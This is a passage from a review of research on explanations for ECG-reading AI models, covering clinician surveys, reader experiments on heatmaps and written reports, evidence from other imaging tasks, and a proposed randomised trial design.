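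Researchers could test the faithfulness of explanations on networks that are known to rely on a particular ECG feature. They could train one network on ECGs in which only the P waves distinguish the two classes, and another on ECGs in which only the rhythm does. They would then count how often people given a heatmap or a counterfactual correctly identify which feature each network uses.

In a test of doctors' decisions, counterfactuals could help with wrong predictions, because the size of the change is informative. If a network predicts atrial fibrillation, but a barely visible change to one T wave switches the prediction to normal rhythm, the doctor has good reason to doubt the first prediction. CoFE would be unlikely to provide this warning, because nothing in its search keeps the change small.

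## What clinicians say about ECG explanations

Clinicians' opinions of ECG explanations differ greatly between studies. In one study, two physicians lost confidence in a network after looking at its heatmaps, while 11 of 12 cardiologists in another agreed that an explanation increased their trust. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the model, the diagnosis, the kind of explanation and the questions asked.

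### Ratings of infarction maps

The usability study by Riek and colleagues is the closest to everyday practice. Three clinicians reviewed 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, together with saliency maps from a network that detects occlusion myocardial infarction. They first judged from the ordinary ECG how likely an infarction was, then rated both the map and their confidence in the model's prediction on a scale from −3 to +3.

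| Rating | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of the map | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness of the map in identifying or ruling out an infarction | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Confidence in the model's predictions | 1.71 | 0.56 |

The clinicians rated the model more highly than its maps. If the standard deviations describe variation between ECGs and the ratings were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the helpfulness ratings were below zero, compared with about one in a thousand confidence ratings.

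The maps may have had little to do with this confidence. No group of clinicians rated the model without seeing maps, so there is nothing to compare the 1.71 with. The clinicians had also just judged each ECG themselves, and someone who has decided that a patient has an infarction will probably trust a model that agrees, whatever the map looks like. They probably often agreed with the model, since the clinicians and the model were about equally accurate, with AUROCs of 0.855 and 0.872.

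The model made about two errors, either missed infarctions or false alarms, for every three infarctions it correctly detected (F1 score 0.747). If the clinicians' confidence was above zero for nearly every ECG, they must have had some confidence in wrong predictions.

The clinicians' main complaint was that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the network's spatial convolutional layers, which combine information from all twelve leads. As a result, the leads that drive the prediction may not be the ones a clinician would choose.

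In some patients, the emphasis on aVL may also have been less odd than it looked. Because aVL depends partly on lead III, an inferior infarction that raises the ST segment in lead III can lower it in aVL. A network could detect the infarction from that depression, and a faithful map would then highlight aVL while the clinician was looking at lead III. This can't explain an emphasis on aVL when the obvious changes are in the chest leads. Even so, a low relevance rating is evidence about how plausible the map seems to clinicians, and the network may still have used the leads that the map highlights.

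### Two physicians and twelve cardiologists

The physicians who lost confidence took part in a study by Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*. The study tested whether doctors could learn from heatmaps how a network tells men's ECGs from women's, as Hicks and colleagues claimed to have done. The study's network classified 74% of the test ECGs correctly. Neither physician could find a waveform feature that consistently matched the highlighted areas, and both concluded that the maps were not useful for this purpose.

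The favourable result comes from *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for classifying heartbeats recorded by wearable devices. The system measures 40 features of each beat, such as QRS duration, and passes them to a collection of decision trees rather than a neural network. SHAP then scores the features, and a language model turns the highest-scoring ones into a short written report. Eleven of the 12 cardiologists agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, and the other was neutral.

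| | Storås and colleagues | Khalid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave opinions | Two physicians with experience in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology | 12 practising cardiologists |
| What the model predicted | The patient's sex | The type of heartbeat |
| What they saw | Grad-CAM heatmaps of ten-second ECGs | Written reports that named and measured features |
| Choice of examples | The 15 normal ECGs the network was most certain about | Representative normal and abnormal beats |
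| How the researchers asked | Interviews and written impressions | Agreement or disagreement with five statements |
| Trust in the model | Fell | Rose, according to 11 of 12 |

The task alone could have produced much of the difference. In one of Khalid and colleagues' examples, the report lists a 162 ms QRS complex and an inverted T wave as signs that a beat is probably a premature ventricular beat. A cardiologist already knows these signs and can check them on the tracing. Doctors have no established way to read a person's sex from an ECG, so the two physicians had nothing to check the heatmaps against, and more training in cardiology might not have helped them much.

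The format also favoured the written reports over the heatmaps. The physicians expected a heatmap to highlight the same part of every QRS complex, because that is how they read an ECG, but most of the maps did not. Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to do so. The network's last convolutional layer had only five positions for the whole ten seconds. Storås and colleagues took their maps from the layer before it, but they say the long recording may still have blurred the highlighting. They suggest using median beats instead, as Hicks and colleagues had done.

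About 93% of the women's heatmaps were almost entirely dark blue, the colour for low importance, compared with 60% of the men's. The physicians guessed that the network had learned typical male patterns and classified an ECG as female if it didn't find them. They may be right, but Grad-CAM alone could also have caused this difference. The network seems to produce a single probability, near 0 for one sex and near 1 for the other. Grad-CAM discards evidence against the output it explains, so if it explained that one number for every ECG, the maps for the sex near 0 would tend to be blank even if the network had learned patterns for both. Applying Grad-CAM to the score with its sign reversed would show whether the women's maps were blank for this reason.

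The written reports were much easier to understand, but not every statement in them was accurate. The report on a normal beat cites a "stable RR-interval", but the measurement behind it is a single interval of 780 ms, which can't show stability. The language model seems to have turned the interval's length into a statement about the regularity of the rhythm. The cardiologists saw reports of this kind, and 11 of the 12 agreed that the explanation of the normal beat was plausible.

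The form of the question probably also raised agreement, because all five statements were favourable to the system and people tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them. With only 12 cardiologists, the 95% confidence interval for the 91.7% figure runs from 61.5% to 99.8%, and that accounts only for the small sample, not for the wording. Fewer cardiologists agreed with stronger statements. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, so at least two of those whose trust had increased did not say this. Seven said that the reports provided new clinical insights.

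Khalid and colleagues write that their survey shows the reports resolve the black box problem, though they acknowledge that it measured perceptions and not the effect on diagnosis. The survey provides little evidence about heatmaps of neural networks. A report can name QRS duration as a reason because it is one of the system's inputs. If a network takes raw voltages instead, someone would have to show that it uses QRS duration at all before an explanation could name it as a reason.

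To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. For example, they could show the same cardiologists the same premature beats and predictions, half with a heatmap and half with a written report. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the two results whether clinicians dislike heatmaps or whether these two physicians disliked unclear maps of an unfamiliar task.

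### Agreement with electrophysiologists

Researchers can compare heatmaps with experts' own interpretations of the ECGs instead of asking the experts whether they trust the model. Gliner, Levy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification*, for a network that reads images of ECGs, including smartphone photographs. They calculated the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel and marked the important pixels in purple. They report a high correlation between their method and the interpretations of three electrophysiologists (cardiologists who specialise in heart rhythm).

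This is better evidence of plausibility than a general rating because the experts' interpretations provide a standard for comparison. It does not measure trust or faithfulness.

The examples also show how easily a map can seem to match a diagnosis. For sinus bradycardia, the first version of the network put purple marks on the long flat stretches between beats, and Gliner and colleagues took this as a sign of a slow rate. After they changed the network to cope better with shadows, the marks fell on the peaks instead, and they interpreted this the same way. Both interpretations are reasonable, and a faithful map may well change when the network does. But the flat stretches and the peaks together make up much of the tracing, so almost any map would seem to match the diagnosis. For sinus tachycardia, a fast rate, they again interpreted highlighted peaks as showing the rate. The marks didn't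 distinguish slow from fast, so a reader had to get that from the ECG.

Gliner and colleagues hope that such maps will help clinicians notice wrong diagnoses. When they added shadows and other artefacts to the pictures, the original network became less accurate, and its map for right bundle branch block highlighted the wrong places, which a doctor might have noticed. But in most of the other examples, the maps didn't highlight the shadows and still looked sensible. One picture for each of eight diagnoses is too few to show whether strange maps usually accompany wrong predictions.

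### What clinicians ask for in interviews

Clinicians judge new AI tools against the ECG software they already have, which many distrust. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, including emergency doctors, anaesthetists, critical care doctors, cardiology trainees, general practitioners and junior doctors. Most did not trust the interpretations that ECG machines print, and some had learned as students to ignore them. One junior doctor described being terrified when the machine reported a heart attack that they could not see on the tracing.

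The clinicians were more hopeful about future AI, and most did not mind whether they could understand how it reached a decision, as long as it was accurate. Several compared it with their own judgement, which also relies partly on instinct. One emergency doctor would rather "know less" in practice, saying that staff already have too much information to deal with. A few did want explanations, either to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients.

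These answers depend on how the researchers defined explainability: being able to fully understand every step an algorithm takes, which few doctors would ask of any test. The same clinicians liked pictures showing which parts of the ECG the software had used. They seem to want something they can take in quickly, and many would like to be able to switch it on when they need it. One worried that drawing attention to one part of an ECG would lead doctors to neglect another.

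The picture they saw came from a rule-based program, not a neural network. The program coloured the ECG according to the QT interval, with cool colours for a normal interval and warm colours for a long one. A doctor can check these colours by measuring the interval on the tracing, but a saliency map, which may look similar, has no corresponding measurement to check.

One trainee anaesthetist said the colouring was convincing because the system must have detected something in the part of the ECG it highlighted, which "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". This inference is reasonable for the QT display, where the program colours the ECG according to what it has measured. It would be a mistake with a heatmap, because the colour doesn't show that the network has detected a clinical sign.

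Doctors in Stockholm were more divided about explanations. For *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026) interviewed 12 physicians who read ECGs daily or almost daily, four of them in cardiology. One said that doctors need to know which part of the ECG the algorithm used. But the same physician, like some of the others, thought complete transparency might be unnecessary, as it is for a blood test such as troponin, a marker of heart muscle damage. Another would accept an unexplained result for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, but wanted more solid evidence if an AI reported atrial fibrillation.

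It makes sense to treat predictions of atrial fibrillation and low ejection fraction differently. A doctor can check for atrial fibrillation on the tracing, and highlighting the right place may speed this up. A prediction of low ejection fraction is more like a blood test, and the reason to rely on it is evidence of how often it is right in similar patients.

Clinicians in several studies asked for information that a heatmap doesn't provide. A physician in Stockholm wanted to know when they could rely on the AI's interpretation without a second opinion. The two physicians who saw Storås and colleagues' heatmaps asked for the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the training data. Allgårdh and colleagues conclude that transparency should include clear reporting of a model's performance, uncertainty, intended use and limitations.

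The interviews are useful for designing a display but can't show how doctors would use one. A doctor who says accuracy is enough may want an explanation the first time she disagrees with a model. None of the Stockholm physicians had used an AI-ECG model in practice, and eight of the 12 joined on other participants' recommendation, so they may have had similar views. The British interviews lasted a median of 21 minutes and were about systems that mostly did not exist yet.

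### Why a high trust rating does not show that trust is warranted

Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz say clinicians have had mixed reactions to saliency maps. They think the maps mostly provide reassurance and rarely change how doctors manage patients. Reassurance helps only if the model is right. Allgårdh and colleagues warn that an explanation can make doctors more willing to accept a prediction without making their decisions more accurate.

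In an invented example, a model is right about 80 of 100 ECGs, and researchers test two kinds of explanation. Doctors accept the same 76 correct predictions with either explanation, but they also accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones with the first and only 4 with the second. In a survey, doctors would probably report more trust with the first explanation, since they accept 92 predictions with it and 80 with the second, even though it leads them to accept four times as many errors.

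A more useful measure is the difference between trust in correct predictions and trust in wrong ones:

$$D=\bar T_{\text{right}}-\bar T_{\text{wrong}}$$

where each T̄ is an average rating. If *D* is zero, the doctors trust the model just as much when it is wrong. An explanation helps them to tell the two apart only if *D* is larger with it than without it, so the researchers also need ratings from doctors who see the prediction alone. Riek and colleagues had confidence ratings and known diagnoses for 100 ECGs, which is enough to calculate *D* for predictions shown with maps. An overall average of 1.71 can't provide it.

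Ratings of helpfulness have a similar weakness. In the study by Riek and colleagues, clinicians judged the likelihood of an infarction before they rated the map, so a positive rating reflects their impression of the map and doesn't show that it improved their diagnoses. A clinician might well find a map helpful because it confirmed what she already thought, even when she and the model were both wrong. To find out whether a map improves diagnoses, researchers need to run an experiment that compares clinicians' decisions with and without it.

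A fluent explanation could also do the most harm when the prediction is wrong. Khalid and colleagues' system most often erred by confusing premature atrial beats with premature ventricular beats, at a rate of 6.4%. Some atrial beats have a wide QRS complex because the impulse travels abnormally through the ventricles. If the system mistook one of these for a ventricular beat, its report could correctly describe the complex as wide and present this as strong evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Both example reports they published explain correct predictions. Asking cardiologists to rate a report on a misclassified atrial beat would have been a harder test of whether their trust was justified.

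A fall in trust also needs scrutiny. Storås and colleagues made heatmaps only for ECGs that the network had classified correctly, so the predictions were correct in the cases where their two physicians lost confidence. Some of that loss may have been deserved, because the network was wrong about a quarter of the time overall, but the physicians could not have learned this from the maps.

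## Whether explanations change clinicians' decisions and catch errors

Overall accuracy can be misleading when researchers compare doctors' decisions with and without explanations. In a hypothetical example, a model is right about 80 of 100 ECGs, and doctors read all 100 under both conditions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors right when the model is right (80 ECGs) | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
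| Doctors right when the model is wrong (20 ECGs) | 10 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
| Doctors right in total | 82 | 82 |

The doctors caught ten of the model's errors without explanations and only six with them. The explanations made them agree with the model more often, which helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. These effects offset each other, so a study that reported only the total would show no difference.

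Suppose explanations raise doctors' accuracy by *g* when the model is right and lower it by *h* when the model is wrong. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, total accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=p\,g-(1-p)\,h$$

In the example, *g* is 5 points, *h* is 20 points and *p* is 0.8, so the change is zero. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same explanations would raise total accuracy by 3.75 points, although the doctors would still catch fewer of its errors. Overreliance is therefore easiest to miss when the model is accurate. Total accuracy also counts a missed heart attack the same as an unnecessary second ECG.

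### Written reasons for 20 ECGs

Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, described an experiment with 44 cardiology readers at the University Hospital of Siena, 25 residents and 19 specialists. A longer journal article, *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), followed. Each reader diagnosed 20 ECGs with help from what they believed was an AI system. About half had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the system's. All the readers saw the system's diagnosis, gave or revised their own, then saw a written reason for the system's diagnosis and could change their answer again. For atrial fibrillation, the reason was the absence of P waves and the irregular timing of the QRS complexes.

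The researchers simulated an AI system that diagnosed 70% of the ECGs correctly, and a cardiologist wrote its explanations. Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or partly irrelevant: four of the nine for moderately difficult ECGs, four of the six for hard ones and none of the five for easy ones. In the first five cases readers saw, both the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, so that early mistakes would not put them off.

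The residents' trust in AI rose significantly during the experiment, but the specialists' did not. The written reasons may have had little to do with the rise. The system the readers had just worked with was more accurate than they were, and its first five answers were perfect. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the diagnoses, since no group saw the diagnoses alone.

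Readers who rated the reasons higher also reported more trust at the end (a correlation of 0.71). Ratings correlated less with trust at the start (0.27), so they don't seem to reflect a general enthusiasm for AI. Higher ratings also went with more changes of diagnosis after reading the reasons (0.57). But readers who change a diagnosis because of a reason will tend to rate it well, so the correlation doesn't show that better reasons would change more diagnoses. The p-value of 0.007 is much larger than a correlation of 0.57 among 44 people would give, so this analysis probably included only about 20 readers or cases.

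*Painting the Black Box White* also reports a correlation with ratings of 0.52 for changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong. Only the first was statistically significant, and the article concludes that good explanations influence readers mainly for the better. However, there were too few observations to show that the two correlations differ.

The most worrying result is that readers did not seem to notice which reasons were flawed. They rated flawed and correct reasons about equally, and both kinds changed about as many diagnoses. The effect size for changed diagnoses was 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). The 2022 version reported 0.33, perhaps because the researchers had counted changed diagnoses differently. Neither difference was significant. If 0.33 is closer to the truth, correct reasons were more persuasive,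 but the study was too small to confirm it.

There was a clearer difference (0.52) between correct and wrong diagnoses by the system, with readers more likely to change their answer after reading a reason for a correct one. They could compare the reason with the tracing, which usually supports a correct diagnosis better than a wrong one.

Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for the possibility that explanations introduce new errors, because a clear and persuasive explanation can mislead its reader. The title of their paper refers to a related problem, that an explanation is a second output describing the first and may leave the model as opaque as before. In their experiment, the explanations did not come from a model at all. Those classed as "flawed" were medically wrong or irrelevant, so the results can't show whether readers would notice an explanation that was good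 cardiology but did not reflect how the model reached its output.

### Marked segments against a written diagnosis

Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me*, came closer to testing a heatmap. They asked 23 physicians at the University Hospital Würzburg to diagnose nine ECGs: three without help, three with the relevant segments marked in colour and three with a written diagnosis. They also tracked the physicians' eye movements.

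| | ECG alone | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

The only statistically significant gain in accuracy was from the ECG alone to the written diagnosis. The marks may still have helped, because calculations from the published p-values show that their true effect could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 25. The accuracy figures come from 21 physicians who each read three ECGs per condition, so one ECG made up a third of a physician's score in each condition.

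The marks drew the physicians' eyes to the right places, but those who looked at the relevant segments for longer were no more accurate. This suggests that many of them needed more help interpreting the segments than finding them. A heatmap has the same limitation, since it shows where to look but not what the segment means.

The research team prepared these marks and always put them in the right place, so they were more accurately placed than any real heatmap. But the test was also unfair to heatmaps, because the physicians saw the marks without a diagnosis, and an AI-ECG display normally shows both. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest testing the marks and a diagnosis together.

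Many of the physicians said the marks were distracting and hard to ignore, and some said the marks disrupted their usual way of reading an ECG. Fourteen of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis. The researchers suggest offering support only on request, so physicians can read the ECG in their own way first.

The study can't show whether marks or diagnoses mislead doctors, because all the support was correct. The researchers had told the physicians that it came from a very good but imperfect algorithm, which may help explain why accuracy reached only 80% when the correct diagnosis was printed beside the tracing. Some physicians must have rejected the diagnosis or given a less specific answer, which earned half credit. Doctors can also rely on a model too little, so an explanation that helped them verify correct diagnoses would be useful even if it didn't help them catch errors.

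### A planned trial of maps for bad recordings

Technicians who record ECGs need to know whether a recording is good enough to read, a simpler question than the cardiologist's. At Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian company that sends ECGs from remote clinics to doctors elsewhere, about 7.5% of examinations are too poor to use, and the patient has often gone home before anyone notices. *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that flags such recordings from an image of the ECG while the patient is still in the clinic.

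On a realistic mix of recordings, about a third of the network's flags were false alarms, and it missed 58% of the bad recordings. Lucic and colleagues interviewed nine people at the company, including four technicians. All nine found saliency maps useful, and almost all thought they were the best kind of explanation for technicians. They thought counterfactual ECGs, which show what a good recording would look like, were better suited to training.

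The researchers then designed a trial in six clinics with three conditions: no AI, the network's flag alone, and the flag with a Grad-CAM map. Each clinic would use two of the conditions, switching halfway through. For every flagged recording, the technician would log whether she agreed with the flag and whether she repeated the ECG. Doctors would later judge which recordings had been unusable. The 2022 paper describes this plan but gives no results.

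This design compares a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation, a comparison that Cabitza and colleagues lacked. The task also suits a heatmap unusually well. If the map highlights a noisy stretch in lead V3, the technician can check that electrode at once, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to rule out. But the maps can't help with bad recordings that the network fails to flag. Six clinics are also few for a trial that assigns whole clinics to conditions, because one unusually careful team could noticeably affect the result.

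### Evidence from other tasks: heatmaps that should have raised the alarm

Larger experiments have tested explanations in other areas of medicine, and several deliberately included wrong advice. Their results may not carry over to ECGs, because a heatmap on a chest X-ray highlights a part of the body that a doctor can name, while one on an ECG highlights a moment in a voltage trace.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published one of the best-known studies of this question in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. The researchers gave them some predictions from a standard AI model and some from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians saw only the predictions. The others also saw heatmaps, according to the University of Michigan's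 *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* gives the results as changes from the 73% accuracy that clinicians achieved without AI.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heatmaps highlighted areas of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. But most of the harm remained, with clinicians who saw the heatmaps still losing 9.1 percentage points of accuracy. Jabbour said the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance.

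This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard at the bedside, because a map of a faulty ECG model would rarely look so obviously wrong. Clinicians did slightly better with heatmaps in both rows of the table, so the result does not show that heatmaps increase overreliance. However, the experiment was an online survey, and clinicians trained to read heatmaps might have noticed more.

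Doctors may not look at explanations more often when an AI's advice is unsafe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had 19 intensive care physicians prescribe fluids and a blood pressure drug in a simulated ward. An AI screen gave safe or unsafe advice along with four kinds of explanation. The physicians' eyes settled on the screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704), but almost all of the increase was on the advice itself. The average for each kind of explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance.

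The physicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how often they looked at it. Ratings like those Riek and colleagues collected for infarction maps may therefore be a poor guide to how doctors use the maps.

### Evidence from other tasks: boxes, examples and text

The form of an explanation also affects how readily doctors accept the advice. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues asked 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some of the advice came with a box around the suspicious area, and some with similar images from earlier patients. The nearest ECG equivalents are a heatmap and a prototype network's matching examples.

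*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which physicians received AI advice explained with either boxes or similar images. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. Neither form of explanation protected them from wrong advice. In those cases they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, which was not a clear difference. Physicians decided faster with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, and the release calls the quick trust that boxes encouraged a double-edged sword. The release describes no group that received advice without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either form was better than none.

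Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once*, did include such a condition. They showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with findings from a model that was right 70% of the time. A quarter of the findings came with no explanation, a quarter with a Grad-CAM map, a quarter with a written explanation and a quarter with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct.

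Overall, participants were similarly accurate in all four conditions. When the model was wrong, however, those with only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants still liked written explanations best and maps least. They also thought the model with maps was about 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made all the versions equally accurate.

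Wrong findings were most dangerous when the radiologists rated the accompanying explanation as mostly correct, as when a text accurately describes a shadow on the lung but gives the wrong cause. In such cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model with the text than with no explanation. A poor explanation of a wrong finding could help, because it gave participants a reason to doubt the model. When explanations were good for right findings and poor for wrong ones, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both text and map than with no explanation.

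ECG software could easily produce the harmful combination. If an infarction model gave a false alarm for a patient with harmless ST elevation, the saliency map might highlight exactly that elevation. The map would be faithful to the model, and the elevation would be real. To reject the prediction, a doctor would have to know that the elevation was harmless, which the map would not show.

### Evidence from other tasks: what an explanation adds to a prediction

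When clinicians see a model's prediction first and its explanation second, most of the improvement tends to come from the prediction. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when the estimate came with an explanation, which showed matching parts of images from the model's training data. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a similar pattern in 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The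 improvement from adding the map was not significant.

In the ultrasound study, participants' confidence rose slightly when they saw explanations, but their trust in the model and their reliance on it did not change significantly. Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if a participant follows the model when its estimate is better than their own, or ignores it when it is worse. By this measure, reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% of the time with them, too small a difference to count as an improvement. With explanations, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Participants would have done better on average by copying the model, whose average error was only 9.4 days.

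Individual results varied widely around these averages. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations had helped them were usually the ones whose estimates had improved. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but with ten participants the study could have found only very strong predictors. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the final improvement.

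Written explanations had larger effects in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025). Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 prescribing problems each, with help from the language model GPT-4o, whose advice was right about 73% of the time. The students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, and their accuracy was the share they gave to the correct one. Half the students saw only the advice, and half also saw a written explanation.

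| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

The explanations raised average accuracy by 3.3 points. By the formula for total accuracy, they would raise it with any advice that was right more than 44% of the time, as long as their effects stayed the same. But they reduced the students' already small chance of catching an error. The loss was greatest among the students one would count on to catch the model's mistakes, those who had the right answer before they saw wrong advice. After seeing it, these students gave the correct drug 35.7% of their points when the advice had no explanation and 21.3% when it had one.

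Khanna and colleagues also tested whether it helps to express uncertainty, for instance by recommending one drug with 70% probability and another with 30%. Even with explanations, students who saw probabilities scored 11.6% on the AI's errors, against 7.3% for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues nevertheless report that probabilities made matters worse, because explaining wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points in this format and by only 3.1 points when the AI named a single drug. But the larger drop was from a higher starting score, so a developer who wants doctors to catch more errors could reasonably prefer the probabilities.

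This experiment's results apply more to written ECG reports than to heatmaps. A language model can write as fluent an argument for a wrong answer as for a right one, and the students had little besides their own knowledge to check it against. A heatmap contains no argument, which may be why heatmaps were less misleading than text in Kayser and colleagues' study and had so little effect in Jabbour's.

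### False confidence or useful evidence?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against using explanations in patient care in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Bhardwaj and colleagues cite the paper's argument that post hoc explanations create an illusion of understanding when doctors apply them to individual decisions. Doctors may then trust the prediction too much. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation of models as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

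The experiments support the claim that doctors are poor at using explanations to detect wrong predictions. Readers in Cabitza's study rated flawed and correct reasons alike, and Jabbour's clinicians largely failed to act on heatmaps that pointed to the wrong part of the X-ray. There is good evidence that written explanations make doctors too confident, but much less that heatmaps do. A heatmap may add little to the prediction and mainly take up the doctor's time and attention. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation and 39.6 seconds with a heatmap.

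Bhardwaj and colleagues reply that a tool with a small benefit and some potential to mislead is not neutral in medicine. Their objection seems right for a suspected infarction in the emergency department, but it matters less for a technician deciding whether to repeat a recording.

The argument for explanations is that they can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians* gives the example of a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would die. A clinician would see that this prediction depends on the staff's judgement of the patient and could go wrong if visiting habits changed. The example is persuasive because the explanation named a feature, which a heatmap can't do.

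Kayser and colleagues' results also show that explanations can improve decisions when they are good for correct predictions and poor for incorrect ones. This is difficult to achieve, and making heatmaps more faithful would help doctors catch only some kinds of error. A faithful heatmap will look odd when an artefact causes the model's error, but normal when the model misjudges a real ECG sign.

Validation measures only a model's average performance across patients. A well-calibrated probability would give a doctor more information about an individual patient, and experiments should compare explanations with this simpler alternative.

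### A trial that could settle the question

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the effect of ECG heatmaps on clinical decisions "remains largely unexplored". They called for randomised reader studies that compare predictions alone with predictions plus explanations, and that measure accuracy, the calibration of doctors' confidence, and how often doctors override the model's errors. Such a study would show whether heatmaps help, but it would also need a group that sees unfaithful maps to show whether faithfulness matters.

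| What the doctor sees | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| The ECG alone | To measure the effect of the prediction |
| The ECG and the model's probability | To provide the main comparison for the maps |
| The same, with a faithful map | To measure the effect of a good explanation |
| The same, with an unfaithful map | To test whether the benefit depends on faithfulness |

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* showed doctors explanations that were deliberately wrong, without telling them so. The researchers shuffled the features and contributions in an explanation, and experts removed any combination that happened to make sense. An ECG trial could similarly show clinicians a saliency map from another patient with the same predicted diagnosis, aligned to the current patient's beats. The map would look plausible but contain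 no information about the model's prediction for the current patient.

The researchers would have to check that the two kinds of map differ. If the model highlights the QRS complex in every patient, another patient's map will be almost as good as the right one, and the trial will find no difference simply because the maps are so similar. Altering the ECG at the points highlighted in the faithful map should change the model's output clearly more than altering it at the same number of points highlighted in the substitute map. The check should include ECGs that the model gets wrong, because a method that gives faithful maps for correct predictions may not do so for errors.

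A study of whether heatmaps help doctors catch errors should use the model's own mistakes on consecutive patients. Invented mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones, and no real heatmap exists for a prediction the model never made. The correct diagnosis should come from another test, such as an angiogram for a blocked artery or an echocardiogram for a low ejection fraction. Including one diagnosis that doctors can check on the ECG and one they can't would show whether heatmaps help only with the first.

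The main results should be two override rates, one for the model's errors and one for its correct predictions:

$$E=\frac{\text{wrong predictions overridden}}{\text{all wrong predictions}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{right predictions overridden}}{\text{all right predictions}}$$

If an explanation leads doctors to reject 10 percentage points more of the model's wrong predictions and also 10 points more of its correct ones, it has made them more suspicious without making them better at recognising errors. Ideally, an explanation would lead doctors to reject more wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones. If both rates rise, researchers need to weigh the errors caught against the correct predictions rejected, and should decide before the trial how many unnecessary second tests would be acceptable to avoid one missed infarction.

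Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing ECG studies. Suppose doctors who see only the prediction override half of the model's errors, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% among doctors who also see heatmaps. If all decisions were independent, each group would need about 384 readings of wrong predictions. But decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.1 and each doctor reads 20 wrong predictions, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many readings, or about 1,100 from 56 doctors.

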